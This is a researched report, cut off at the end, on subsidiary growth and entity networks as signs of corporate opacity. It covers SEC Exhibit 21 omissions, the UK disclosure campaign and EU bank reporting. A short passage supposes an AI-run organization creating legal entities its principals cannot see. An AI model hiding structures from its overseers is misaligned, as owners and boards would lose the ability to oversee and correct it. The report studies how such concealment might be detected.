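# Subsidiary growth and corporate entity networks as signs of opacity

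## Legal entities, corporate groups and what outsiders can see

A corporate group is a parent company together with all the entities it controls. Most large businesses are corporate groups, with dozens or hundreds of separate companies, partnerships and trusts behind one familiar name, often in many countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations Statistics Division run a public database of such groups, the Multinational Enterprise Information Platform (MEIP). According to the OECD's *Monitoring multinational enterprises* (2025), the platform matches over 130,000 subsidiaries to the world's 500 largest multinationals by market value, an average of about 260 each.

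No public body has a complete map of corporate groups. Pilgrim and Ang (2024) explain in *The OECD-UNSD Multinational Enterprise Information Platform* that a national statistical office sees only the part of a group that operates in its own country, and that confidentiality rules usually stop it from sharing company data, even with other statistical offices. Investors, journalists and researchers therefore piece together the structure of groups from annual reports, registries, identifier databases and sometimes leaks. How much they can learn this way depends on what a legal entity is and why firms form so many of them.

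### What a legal entity is

A legal entity is a company, partnership, trust or similar body that can legally own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) reduces it to two attributes. It has designated managers who can commit it to contracts, and a designated pool of assets from which its creditors can collect. That pool is at least partly separate from the assets of its owners and managers.

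The separation protects assets in both directions. Suppose the sole shareholder of a bakery company goes bankrupt because of private debts. Her personal creditors can take her shares, but the bakery's own creditors keep first claim on its ovens. Hansmann and Kraakman call this affirmative asset partitioning. If the bakery fails instead, its creditors have no claim on her house. This is limited liability, which they call defensive asset partitioning. Limited liability is much better known, but they consider affirmative partitioning more important because firms could not feasibly create it by contract alone.

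This definition does not require staff, premises or any business activity. A shell company, which has no significant operations or staff of its own, is as much a legal entity as a carmaker is.

### Control and consolidated accounts

A subsidiary is an entity that another company controls, usually through a majority of its votes. Under section 1159 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, *Meaning of “subsidiary” etc*, a company is a subsidiary if its parent holds a majority of the voting rights, is a member with the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or is a member that controls a majority of the votes under an agreement with other members. A subsidiary's own subsidiaries also count as subsidiaries of the parent, however long the chain.

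Accountants use a broader test. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), which applies in many countries outside the United States, an investor controls an entity when it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's returns, is exposed to those returns, and can use its power to affect them. This power usually comes from shares, but it can also come from contracts. In some financing vehicles, votes cover only administrative matters, and contracts determine everything that affects returns.

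The boundary of a group also depends on the purpose of the count, so two accurate counts of one firm's subsidiaries can differ. US accounting rules require a firm to consolidate any entity that it majority-owns or otherwise controls. Agarwal, Chen and Utke (2025) point out in *Determinants of Corporate Organizational Structure* that US tax law permits consolidation only at 80 percent ownership or more, and never for partnerships.

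Consolidation combines the accounts of a group's companies as if they were a single business. *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, a guide by the accountancy firm Moore, describes how to add together like items from parent and subsidiary, cancel the parent's investment against its share of the subsidiary's equity, and remove whatever the entities owe one another. Suppose a parent has $40 million in cash, shares in one subsidiary that cost $60 million, and a $30 million loan to that subsidiary. The subsidiary has a factory worth $100 million and owes $30 million to the parent and $10 million to a bank. The consolidated balance sheet includes the $40 million of cash, the $100 million factory and the $10 million of bank debt, but not the shares or the internal loan.

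Legally, though, the parent and the subsidiary are still two companies. The bank lent to the subsidiary, so it cannot collect from the parent's $40 million unless the parent gave a guarantee. A reader of the consolidated figures alone could not tell which entity holds the cash, or even that there are two.

Consolidated accounts do not include every subsidiary. An investment fund may place its holdings in an intermediate company that exists only to reduce tax and has no activity of its own. The committee that interprets the international standard concluded in 2014 that the fund should not consolidate such a company. The fund instead reports the company at fair value, as it would any other investment.

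### Why groups form entities

The textbook reason to create a subsidiary is to limit liability. A chemicals group that puts a hazardous plant into its own company hopes that anyone the plant injures can sue only that company. This does not always work; Agarwal and colleagues cite 3M and Johnson & Johnson as firms that tried and failed to move legal liabilities into subsidiaries. Hansmann and Squire (2016), in *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, judge that legally separating companies within a group brings fewer benefits than separating a firm from its shareholders, often at a higher cost. The plant company leaves the usual records: an entry in the company registry (the official body that records the existence, officers and filings of companies in a jurisdiction), perhaps its own accounts, and its name on permits and lawsuits.

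Tax is a second motive, and companies set up for tax reasons leave thinner records. A group may place patents, loans or shareholdings in a company in a tax haven, a jurisdiction that taxes the income from them lightly or not at all. There is no agreed list of tax havens, but many publish little about the companies they register. An outsider may find only a name, a formation date and an agent's address. When Pilgrim and Ang's team tried to confirm links of this kind, they sometimes found no evidence beyond the data that had suggested the link, especially for special purpose entities in places with loose reporting rules.

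Licensing rules may require a foreign bank or insurer to operate through a local company with its own capital and board. Such companies are among the easiest to find, because they usually appear on the financial regulator's published list of licence holders as well as in the ordinary company registry.

Financing assets separately can create many entities. A special purpose entity holds one asset or one pool of loans and borrows against it, so lenders need to assess only that asset or pool. A leasing business that finances each aircraft this way has one company per aircraft. Special purpose entities that trade in financial markets often need a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide and comes with a public record. Corporate filings are a less reliable way to find these entities. Agarwal and colleagues report an earlier finding that, among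 US firms whose annual reports confirmed that they used special purpose entities, roughly a quarter named none in Exhibit 21, the list of subsidiaries that a US public company attaches to its annual report.

An acquisition can add hundreds of existing entities to a group in a day. The buyer takes on the target's subsidiaries and may keep them because contracts and licences belong to particular companies and are easier to preserve where they are. Stock exchange announcements record the deal, but the renaming, merging and liquidation of companies afterwards can continue for years in the registries, and the MEIP team found these changes hard to follow.

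Tax records can be used to measure partly how much of this is routine. In a preliminary draft, Agarwal and colleagues used confidential US tax returns from 2007 to 2018 to reconstruct the domestic structures of 22,218 parent corporations with at least one subsidiary. The average parent had about 8 subsidiaries, and the average structure had 2.2 levels, counting the parent as the first. The number of subsidiaries was fairly flat among firms with less than $100 million in assets and rose sharply above that, though every size class included at least one firm with more than 125. Within the same firm over time, the number rose with size, borrowing and share issues, and fell as tax rates rose. Business complexity was the most consistent predictor. The counts exclude foreign subsidiaries, so they understate the size of multinational groups. The researchers suggest that such a model could help the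 US tax authority identify firms whose internal structure changes in an "abnormal" way.

### The entity graph

An entity graph is a network whose nodes are legal entities and people and whose links are ownership, directorship or shared addresses. An invented example has five entities and two people. Alder Inc. is a listed US parent company. Alder Trading Ltd is its English sales company, and Alder Finance BV is a Dutch company that issues bonds. Birch Ltd holds patents and is registered in a tax haven whose registry publishes neither owners nor directors. Cedar Ltd is an English property company. Ms Rao is a company director, and Mr Lind is an investor.

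| Link | Where an outsider would find it |
|---|---|
| Alder Inc. owns Alder Trading Ltd | Exhibit 21 of Alder Inc.'s annual report |
| Alder Inc. owns Alder Finance BV | Level 2 data, the part of the Dutch company's LEI record that says which company consolidates it |
| Alder Inc. owns Birch Ltd | A leak or a court file, if Birch is small enough for Alder to leave it out of Exhibit 21 |
| Ms Rao is a director of Alder Trading Ltd | The UK company registry |
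| Ms Rao is a director of Birch Ltd | A leak or a court file |
| Mr Lind owns 60 percent of Cedar Ltd | The UK register of people with significant control |
| Cedar Ltd and Alder Trading Ltd share an address | The UK company registry |

Mr Lind is Cedar's beneficial owner, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The term is easy to confuse with "parent", which means another company. A researcher can trace a company through several parents without reaching a person. Pilgrim and Ang single out the UK register for letting outsiders follow chains of control, and add that coverage elsewhere depends heavily on the jurisdiction.

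Without a leak, Birch Ltd and two of the seven links are missing from the graph, and nothing in the rest of it shows that they are missing. The shared address, in contrast, could suggest a link that doesn't exist. Mr Lind might be a silent partner of Alder, or Cedar and Alder Trading might use the same accountant. The MEIP team found many false links of this sort, where an outside firm hosted a website or ran a social media account for a company it had no stake in. The team accepted an entity as part of a group only if the parent held more than half of the votes, and its staff checked roughly 30,000 companies by hand for the 2022 data, about a quarter of the total.

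Joint ventures need separate handling. General Mills and Nestlé jointly own Cereal Partners Worldwide, so a program that follows ownership links in both directions would merge the two food companies into a single group. MEIP prevents this by following such links only downward, from each parent to the venture.

Even a large graph omits much of a group's internal structure. MEIP's 2022 data contained over 65 million links, more than 99 percent of them from bulk sources such as website certificates and identifier databases, not from annual reports. The typical group had about 250 companies. The team could name the immediate parent of only 18 percent of subsidiaries, so an outsider can often tell that a company belongs to a group without knowing where in the group it sits. Later releases use even more indirect evidence. The OECD's *Why do multinational enterprises matter?* (2026) mentions website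 tracking codes, such as a shared Google Analytics account, as a new way to connect companies.

### Hidden from outsiders, hidden from the people in charge

Opacity to outsiders means that the public, investors or regulators cannot see an organization's structure. Pilgrim and Ang note that Apple, for example, declared 19 affiliates in 12 jurisdictions for its 2022 financial year, while its website indicated a physical presence in most countries. US rules allow companies to omit subsidiaries below a size threshold. The short list is not evidence that Apple's own managers were unaware of its structure, because they need figures from every entity the company controls to prepare consolidated accounts.

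An organization is opaque to its principals when the people entitled to direct it (its owners, board and senior managers) cannot see its structure. For example, a bank might let its country managers set up companies for individual deals. Each manager registers each company correctly, with directors' names on the public file, but head office keeps no central list. The board would be unable to name these companies, even though a patient outsider could find them in the registries.

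Bank supervisors treat this as a practical danger. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international body of banking supervisors, warns that complex or non-transparent structures may impede oversight by the board, senior management and outside supervisors. It recommends a central process for approving new entities and dissolving dormant ones, and regular audits of the structure. Earlier principles from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, described this duty as "know-your-structure".

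A group can be opaque to both outsiders and its own board, as the imagined bank would be if its managers had registered their companies in tax havens. Public records give direct evidence only of opacity to outsiders. Evidence of what a board knows has to come from inside the organization, from its entity list, board papers, audits, or testimony after something has gone wrong.

The distinction matters for the claim that a rapid, unexplained rise in the number of an organization's legal entities would be a sign of an AI-run organization building structures that its own principals cannot see. An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whatever formal roles humans hold. For the claim to hold, the rise would have to appear in records that outsiders can reach, be distinguishable from the growth that financing, tax planning and acquisitions produce anyway, and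 be evidence of what the principals know.

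## Google, Oracle and the shrinking US subsidiary lists

For most US public companies, Exhibit 21, the subsidiary list filed with the annual report, is the most detailed public record of where the group has its legal entities, but companies have wide freedom to shorten it. Google named 117 subsidiaries for 2009 and removed almost all of them from its list a year later, although most still existed. Inferring growth or secrecy from these lists therefore requires knowing what the law makes companies include.

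### What companies must list

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires a company to list all its subsidiaries, the state or country in which each is organized, and the names under which they do business. This requirement is in Item 601(b)(21) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of company filings. A draft of *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2018) reprints the item, which also allows large omissions. A company may leave out any subsidiaries that, taken together as a single company, would not amount to a "significant subsidiary". It may also leave out wholly owned companies in one line of business, such as chain stores, if it names their immediate parent and gives the number omitted in the United States and abroad. This second allowance does not extend to banks, insurers and other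 federally regulated subsidiaries.

Rule 1-02(w) of Regulation S-X, the SEC's accounting rulebook, defines "significant". In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Form and Content of and Requirements for Financial Statements*, a subsidiary is significant if it meets any one of these tests:

- **Investment test:** the group's investments in the subsidiary and advances to it exceed 10 percent of the group's total assets. (Acquisitions, disposals and some internal mergers have their own versions.)
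- **Asset test:** the group's share of the subsidiary's assets, after cancelling internal balances, exceeds 10 percent of the group's total assets.
- **Income test:** the group's share of the subsidiary's pre-tax profit or loss exceeds 10 percent of the group's own profit or loss, and its share of the subsidiary's revenue exceeds 10 percent of group revenue. The revenue condition drops out if either the group or the subsidiary did not have material revenue in each of the past two years.

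The SEC added the revenue condition when it amended the definition in 2020. The older text, which Dyreng and colleagues reprint, based the income test on income alone. A subsidiary that licenses patents to outside customers and earns 15 percent of the group's profit but only 6 percent of its revenue would have met the old income test but does not meet the present one. It might still count as significant because of its assets, but patents that a group developed itself often have little value on a balance sheet.

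Suppose a group has 200 small subsidiaries, each with 0.04 percent of its assets, for a total of 8 percent. If their combined investment and income figures also stay below the thresholds, the company may lawfully name none of them. It could form 50 more of the same size and still name none, because all 250 would hold exactly 10 percent and the test requires more than that. Adding any number of shell companies with no assets, income or money from the group would not change any of the totals.

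This seriously weakens the idea that outsiders could see a burst of new entities. Exhibit 21 is least likely to include small new companies. It also lists subsidiaries as of year-end, so a company formed and dissolved within one financial year need never appear.

Even a full list shows little about how the companies in a group are connected. Catalyst Cooperative, which publishes data on US energy companies, has extracted these exhibits into a table, *core sec10k quarterly exhibit 21 company ownership*. It describes the originals as unstructured text or PDF attachments that may omit the percentage owned, and warns that its machine-learning extraction contains errors and gaps. A researcher comparing two years of this data therefore has to check whether a missing name was absent from the filing or missed by the software.

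### From 117 names to three

Google's *List of Subsidiaries of Registrant* for 2009 has 36 US companies and 81 foreign ones. Fifteen of the names begin with DoubleClick, an advertising business that Google bought in 2008, and many others belong to smaller acquisitions. The list also includes two Bermuda companies and one in the Netherlands Antilles, the kind of entry that journalists and tax campaigners look for.

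Gramlich and Whiteaker-Poe (2013) compared this list with the next one and did the same for Oracle. According to their abstract, which the campaign group Tax Justice Network reprinted, 98 percent of Google's subsidiaries and 99 percent of Oracle's disappeared from Exhibit 21 between 2009 and 2010. The researchers searched the available public company registries in March 2012 and found that at least 65 percent of the missing subsidiaries had still been active when the companies filed their 2010 lists.

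The remaining 35 percent had not necessarily closed. Some registries are not open to the public, so the search could establish only a minimum number of surviving subsidiaries. Even at that minimum, most of the fall in listed subsidiaries came from a change in disclosure, not from closures.

Other accounts agree on the scale of the drop but not on every date. *From Google to FedEx*, a *Wall Street Journal* report copied on the Mutual Fund Observer forum, says Oracle listed more than 400 subsidiaries in its 2010 annual report and eight by 2012, five of them in Ireland. It says Google's list fell to two, both Irish, and FedEx's fell from more than 150 to 23 in its 2009 report.

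Alphabet, Google's parent since 2015, still publishes a very short list of subsidiaries. Its *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), filed on 5 February, lists three Delaware companies: Google LLC, XXVI Holdings Inc. and Alphabet Capital US LLC. Alphabet states that it omitted subsidiaries that, taken together, would not be significant at the end of 2025.

Such a list can leave out many entities. *Google's corporate structure in Ireland* (2023), a chart by the Irish business publication The Currency, contains about two dozen entities, none of which is on Alphabet's 2026 list. Four of them (Google Ireland Limited, Google Ireland Holdings, Aegino and Google International LLC) were on Google's list for 2009, so the older list disclosed more about the Irish business.

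None of this proves that Google, Oracle or Alphabet broke the rule. Scott Dyreng, an accounting professor at Duke University, explained why a breach is hard to prove in an interview for the university's Fuqua School of Business, *Majority of Publicly Traded U.S. Multinational Firms Use Tax Havens*. A company whose list shrinks can reply that it used to name insignificant subsidiaries voluntarily and has stopped. To show a breach, an outsider would need to know the size of the omitted companies, and Exhibit 21 contains no financial figures.

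A company might also argue that naming a holding company near the top accounts for everything below it, because the definition measures a subsidiary "including its subsidiaries". On that reading, three names could cover almost all of Alphabet. But the omission clause refers to the "unnamed subsidiaries", which on its plain wording includes companies below a named parent. In their draft, Dyreng and colleagues take the stricter view that the exhibit should give names and locations for at least 90 percent of a firm's assets and income. Alphabet's list does not show which reading the company used, or whether it would satisfy both.

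### Checking the lists against tax returns

Dyreng and three co-authors worked around the missing figures by using confidential tax returns. They had access because two of them held academic posts while working at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, under a special arrangement, and another was a full-time IRS employee. The published study, Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues (2020), compares Exhibit 21 with tax filings for 2006 to 2015.

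The tax data come from Form 5471, on which US companies report the country, balance sheet, income and ownership of each foreign corporation they control. Companies have good reason to file it honestly, because an omission can bring a penalty of $10,000 per subsidiary per year and leaves the whole corporate tax return open to audit. The form is also confidential, so filing it brings no bad publicity.

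According to the 2018 draft, the researchers used a program to search each Exhibit 21 for the name of every country. For each firm, country and year, they counted an omission if the firm's tax forms showed a subsidiary there large enough to meet the asset test but the exhibit named none in that country. They matched by country because companies do not always write a subsidiary's name the same way in both filings.

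This definition misses many possible breaches. A firm with three large Bermuda companies could name only one of them and still pass. The draft did not apply the investment and income tests because the tax form lacked enough detail. The published study also notes that Form 5471 covers only corporations, whereas Exhibit 21 should include partnerships and other entities too. It describes its estimates as a lower bound.

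Even so, they found that most firms complied. In the published study, they judge nondisclosure to be low overall and consider Exhibit 21 a reasonable guide, for most purposes, to where firms have significant subsidiaries. Omissions were more common when the subsidiary was in a tax haven, when the firm received heavy media attention, or when it showed other signs of weak disclosure, such as comment letters, in which SEC staff question a company about its filings.

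Public statements about the size of the problem seem to conflict because they count different things. The country and firm percentages below are preliminary and come from the 2018 draft, which used tax filings for 2005 to 2013 and more than 125,000 combinations of firm, country and year.

| What is counted | Share with an omission | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, country and year | 0.6% | Dyreng and colleagues, 2018 draft |
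| The same, tax havens only | 1.56% | Dyreng and colleagues, 2018 draft |
| The same, other countries | 0.31% | Dyreng and colleagues, 2018 draft |
| SEC filings that conceal a tax haven presence | about 8% | Dyreng's interview with Duke |
| Firms with at least one omission in the whole period | 15% | Dyreng and colleagues, 2018 draft |

If 100 annual filings come from firms that each operate in 12 countries, and eight of the filings leave out one tax haven each, the omission rate is 8 percent of filings but only about 0.7 percent (8 in 1,200) of firm-country-years. This hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. It doesn't reproduce the study's calculation, and the interview doesn't explain exactly how Dyreng arrived at his 8 percent.

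The country-level rate of 0.6 percent may also understate how often firms failed to name a subsidiary they had to disclose. Its denominator appears to include countries where a firm had only small subsidiaries, which it was not required to disclose.

In the draft's data, a tax haven location raised the probability that a subsidiary was omitted by about 0.67 percentage points, roughly doubling the average. The increase was about three times as large for havens such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as for havens with larger economies, such as Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland, where a company could plausibly have customers or staff. Britain and Germany, which are not havens, were also among the ten countries with the highest omission rates. Firms were also more likely to leave out subsidiaries in politically risky countries, and less likely to omit any if one of the four largest accountancy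 firms audited them.

The draft also covers wider reporting problems. About a third of all firms restated their accounts at least once during the period, and firms that had omitted a significant subsidiary were 8.5 percentage points more likely to have done so. They were also 5.9 points more likely to have received an SEC comment letter, from a base of about 71 percent, and 10.1 points more likely to have received one about tax, from a base of about 25 percent.

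Dyreng and colleagues still mention the comment letters in their published abstract, but not restatements, so the restatement figure deserves less weight. The comment-letter result could also be partly circular, because in the draft they found nearly 200 cases in which SEC staff had written to firms about Exhibit 21 itself. These are associations across firms, so an omission might justify a closer look at a company's reporting, but it is weak evidence of any particular wrongdoing.

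In the tax comparison, the researchers could detect an omission only because the company had reported the same subsidiary to the IRS, so at least the people who prepared its tax return knew it existed. Like Apple's short list, these omissions are evidence of opacity to outsiders, not to principals.

### Did publicity shorten the lists?

Given the timing, public scrutiny may have led companies to shorten their lists. In 2009, Dyreng wrote a program to collect subsidiary locations from company filings and put the results online for anyone to download. He recalled in the Duke interview that many firms then faced criticism over their offshore arrangements, and that some drastically cut the number of subsidiaries they disclosed after bad publicity. Journalists were also reading the exhibits directly. The 2018 draft traced 821 downloads of Exhibit 21 between 2004 and 2013 to 17 media outlets, including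 294 to *The New York Times*, and the number of downloads rose over the period.

The statistical evidence is consistent with this. In the draft's estimates, doubling the number of articles about a firm was associated with an increase of about 0.17 percentage points in the omission rate, which averaged 0.6 percent. Larger firms were less likely to omit subsidiaries after controlling for coverage, so size alone does not explain the result. Media coverage predicted omissions in tax havens but had no detectable effect in other countries. This pattern would be expected if firms feared stories about tax, whereas a general wish to save paperwork would not obviously produce it.

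Still, newspapers do not choose their subjects at random. A firm with an aggressive tax strategy may attract reporters and may also prefer to say little about its havens, even without press coverage. The study shows which firms omitted subsidiaries, but it does not isolate the effect of scrutiny from other influences. The published paper also cites research in which firms did not change their tax avoidance after critical coverage. A firm can keep its tax arrangements and stop naming the companies involved, so publicity may change disclosure without changing tax avoidance.

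Dyreng and colleagues measured omissions of subsidiaries large enough that firms should have named them, but most of the entities that Google and Oracle dropped may have been small, and their removal lawful. A result about likely breaches cannot establish why a company used a legal exemption. Publicity is a plausible cause of the large shrinkage from 2009 to 2012, perhaps the most plausible one, but the evidence for Google and Oracle is mainly timing. The British campaign for full subsidiary lists allows a better test because it put named companies under direct pressure.

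Whatever the reason, companies risked little by leaving subsidiaries out. When they wrote the draft, the researchers knew of no firm that the SEC had fined for omitting a significant subsidiary. Dyreng later described the penalties as small. The SEC cannot lawfully see the tax returns that would reveal an omission, so it cannot repeat the researchers' check.

### Two lists from the same banks

Large US financial groups also report their structures to the Federal Reserve, which supervises them, so a second comparison is possible without confidential tax data. In *Lax SEC Reporting Requirements Allow Companies to Omit Over 85 Percent* (2016), the advocacy group Citizens for Tax Justice compared these reports with SEC filings for 27 companies. The companies reported 16,389 entities to the Federal Reserve and 2,210 subsidiaries to the SEC, about 13 percent as many. In tax havens, they reported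 2,836 entities to the Federal Reserve and 401 subsidiaries to the SEC.

| Company | Reported to the Federal Reserve | Reported to the SEC | Tax haven entities, Federal Reserve | Tax haven entities, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 3,057 | 76 | 987 | 17 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2,763 | 788 | 669 | 188 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2,051 | 43 | 385 | 4 |
| Bank of America | 1,487 | 98 | 109 | 21 |
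| Northern Trust | 63 | 73 | 29 | 32 |
| Regions Financial | 29 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Northern Trust and Regions Financial named more companies to the SEC than to the Federal Reserve, so each list can omit companies that the other includes. The Federal Reserve also allows exclusions, so even the larger total may be too low. The companies also differ in how much they use the SEC's exemption. Morgan Stanley supplied more than a third of all the SEC names in the comparison, while Goldman Sachs supplied about 3 percent, even though its Federal Reserve list was slightly longer than Morgan Stanley's.

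Citizens for Tax Justice campaigns for companies to disclose every subsidiary, and in its headline it blames the gap on the SEC's rules. That is fair, because a bank can have thousands of entities that are insignificant both separately and together. The comparison does not show that the banks broke those rules. The group also suggests that if the banks' pattern held for all Fortune 500 companies, they might have over 50,000 tax haven subsidiaries, compared with the 7,622 they disclosed. This estimate is much less secure, because banks and their clients use separate companies for loans, funds and leases on a scale that a food manufacturer would have no reason to match.

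An outsider counting entities should look for a second register before interpreting the first. An analyst with only Exhibit 21 would have placed Goldman Sachs below American Express, which named 136 subsidiaries to the SEC. On the Federal Reserve's count, Goldman had more than eight times as many entities as American Express. The larger count also shows that Goldman could compile a list of about 3,000 companies for a supervisor, but not whether its board could have explained the purpose of them all.

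### The SEC's 2026 review

Campaigners have petitioned the SEC to require disclosure of all subsidiaries, regardless of size (*Comments on Rulemaking Petition*). Citizens for Tax Justice also wanted each company to give its subsidiaries' locations, their relationship to the parent and their legal entity identifiers. The SEC considered entity identifiers for Exhibit 21 in its *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K*, but Alphabet's 2026 exhibit gives only names and jurisdictions.

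In January 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins invited comments on reforming Regulation S-K as a whole, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026), published in August, listed a proposal called "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", planned for October. Its stated aim was to make it easier for companies to disclose material information and for shareholders to obtain it. None of the entries printed in the agenda mentioned subsidiary lists.

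On 13 November, the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the disclosure of executive and director pay under Item 402, but none to Exhibit 21. *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the pay proposal as the second of three parts of Atkins's programme. The first, in May, dealt with categories of filing company. Reform of Regulation S-K's business, risk and governance requirements was still to come in late November, so the review could still reach Exhibit 21. A duty to name every small subsidiary looks unlikely, though, because Atkins wants to cut reporting burdens and focus disclosure on what is financially material to investors. A thousand companies with almost no assets would usually not meet that standard.

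## FTSE 100 companies and European banks under fuller disclosure

The Companies Act 2006 requires a UK company to name every subsidiary, however small, so British companies cannot lawfully shorten their lists as Google and Oracle did. In 2010, about half of the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange by market value, were breaking this rule. Nearly all of them complied within two years, after a campaign by the anti-poverty charity ActionAid.

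### The missing lists

Companies House (2013), the UK company registry, reported on how well large companies were meeting their duty to list their subsidiaries. A company had to put the complete list in the notes to its accounts. If the list was too long, it could name the principal subsidiaries there and attach the rest to its next annual return, a non-tax form covering directors and shares. Many large companies promised this attachment but never filed it.

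Campaigners noticed the non-compliance before Companies House acted on it. In *Action Aid*, a post on his tax blog, Murphy recalled a 2009 check that found only 33 of the FTSE 100 complying. ActionAid went through the filings again in 2010 because it needed the subsidiary lists to publicise the companies' use of tax havens. It warned companies that they risked bad publicity, and early in 2011 it complained to Companies House about 49 of them. Within days, 13 companies, including the supermarket chain Morrisons and the insurer Standard Life, told a newspaper that they would refile. By the time Vince Cable, the business secretary, announced an investigation, 27 of the 49 had complied, according to Accountancy Age's *Cable to investigate tax haven subsidiaries*.

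ActionAid's findings, published in October 2011, covered 34,216 subsidiaries, joint ventures and associates, a quarter of them in tax havens, according to The Independent's *British firms attacked for routine use of tax havens*. Only two companies, Fresnillo and Hargreaves Lansdown, declared none in tax havens. ActionAid's Martin Hearson wrote in *We identified over 8,000 firms hiding in tax havens* that in most cases the information "had to be dragged out of" the companies through complaints.

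The figure of a quarter depends on which places count as havens. Research publicised by the Tax Justice Network put more than 90 percent of FTSE 100 subsidiaries in "secrecy jurisdictions", but almost half of those subsidiaries were in the UK. An address in a haven also does not establish a motive. Barclays, which had 174 companies in the Cayman Islands, told Tax Journal that it used foreign companies for securitisations, fiduciary services and fund management (*ActionAid's tax haven report does not prove avoidance*).

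Anyone counting subsidiaries from these filings would have seen some groups expand suddenly in 2011. Much of that growth would not have been real, because a company's first full list includes entities it has owned for years. The reverse happened with Google, which appeared to shrink when it listed fewer subsidiaries.

Some companies complied only after outside pressure. ActionAid's *How tax havens plunder the poor* (2013) says that one in ten of the UK's largest multinationals failed to disclose again in 2011–12, until the charity reported them. When Companies House checked the FTSE 350, a wider index that includes the FTSE 100, it found that 124 of the 290 companies with a duty to file a list had apparently not filed a full one. It wrote to all 124, and 119 had complied by 5 September 2013. The other five had promised to.

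So many companies produced a list on request that their staff probably either had the information or could assemble it. This suggests that the missing lists made the companies opaque mainly to outsiders. Companies House did not report checking whether the new lists were complete, so "compliance" here means that a company had filed what appeared to be a full list.

### Tax rates and haven companies after the campaign

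The campaign let researchers compare companies that ActionAid had pushed into disclosure with companies that were already disclosing. Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2016), in *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior*, concluded that the pressure raised the tax expense of the companies that had not complied. The figures below come from their 2014 working paper, and the published ones may differ.

They measured tax avoidance by the effective tax rate, which is a company's tax expense divided by its pre-tax profit. Because the UK was cutting its corporate tax rate during the period, they subtracted each year's official rate from the effective rate. A company with £100 million of profit and £24 million of tax, in a year when the official rate was 28 percent, would score minus 4 percentage points.

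The sample covered 72 companies from 1997 to 2012, 34 of them in the pressured group. From 2010, the pressured companies' tax rate rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to the others, after controls for size, debt, profitability and fixed differences between companies. For a company with the group's median profit of £618 million, that is about £23 million more tax a year.

The estimate is relative to the comparison companies. The pressured companies' raw average barely changed, from 0.4 points below the official rate before the campaign to 0.6 points below it afterwards, while the comparison companies' average went from 2.7 points above to 2.0 points below. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the pressured companies' rate would also have fallen without ActionAid's campaign.

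A change in UK tax law may have reduced tax mainly for the comparison companies. In July 2009 the UK stopped taxing dividends that companies received from foreign businesses in which they had a significant investment. The comparison companies were larger and had slightly more of their subsidiaries in havens, so they may have gained more from the change. Dyreng and colleagues reply that they found no significant difference between the groups' trends in 2009. But the change took effect halfway through 2009, so its first full year was 2010, when the campaign also began.

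The timing also raises doubt, because the year-by-year estimates already show an effect of 5 points in 2010, before the formal complaint and well before the publicity of October 2011. According to the published article, ActionAid had begun to press companies directly in 2010. The working paper also cites a survey in which tax executives said they could unwind about 40 percent of their tax positions within six months. Companies could therefore have responded that quickly, but a full-sized effect in the first year is still surprising.

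The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The 3.7-point estimate has a p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) of 0.048, but this comes from a one-sided test, which considers only increases. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The researchers had no figures for the pressured companies' haven subsidiaries from before the campaign, because those companies had not published full lists. They could only compare the lists for 2010 and 2011. Every 100 additional subsidiaries were associated with about 19 more in tax havens among companies that had always complied, and about 9 more among the pressured companies. Any haven subsidiaries that a company dissolved before filing its first full list would not appear in the data, so nobody can tell from this study how many the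 campaign closed.

Together, the two measures provide the best evidence that companies changed more than their paperwork. The relative rise in tax was 6.9 points in the part of the sample where companies had reduced the share of their subsidiaries in small havens, and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in the rest. Subsidiaries in these havens seldom do much real business, so they are easy to close.

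### Banks and country-by-country reports

Since 2014, EU law has required European banks to publish country-by-country reports, which give turnover, employees, pre-tax profit, tax and public subsidies for each country where they operate. The banks' accounts already listed subsidiaries and their locations, so the reports mainly added financial and staffing figures. Barclays, for example, reported an after-tax profit of €590 million in Luxembourg for 2014, with 30 full-time employees, which a list of its companies there would not have shown.

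Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane (2025), in *Banks' tax disclosure, financial secrecy, and tax haven heterogeneity*, tested whether the rule led banks to leave tax havens. They compared 31 large banks with 29 insurers, which had no such duty until the EU extended it to all large multinationals in 2024. They collected the subsidiary data by hand from each group's accounts for 2011 to 2019.

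The number of haven subsidiaries fell by about 32.5 percent at banks relative to insurers. As in the British study, part of this gap came from the comparison group. In separate analyses of the two groups, the insurers' increase was statistically significant but the banks' decline was not. Some banks did cut sharply. Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's second largest bank, went from 101 haven subsidiaries in 2013 to 23 in 2019.

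The fall was concentrated in small havens and in havens with high financial secrecy. Seven larger low-tax economies, including Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland, had no detectable change. Banks also reduced the number of haven countries they operated in, while the number of their subsidiaries elsewhere did not fall relative to insurers'. A general simplification of group structures would not produce this pattern.

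In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2021, Eberhartinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about location but the opposite one about reputation. In both versions, they used ratings of how much criticism each bank had attracted from the press, campaigners and governments.

| | December 2021 version | July 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Haven subsidiaries as a share of all subsidiaries | Number of haven subsidiaries |
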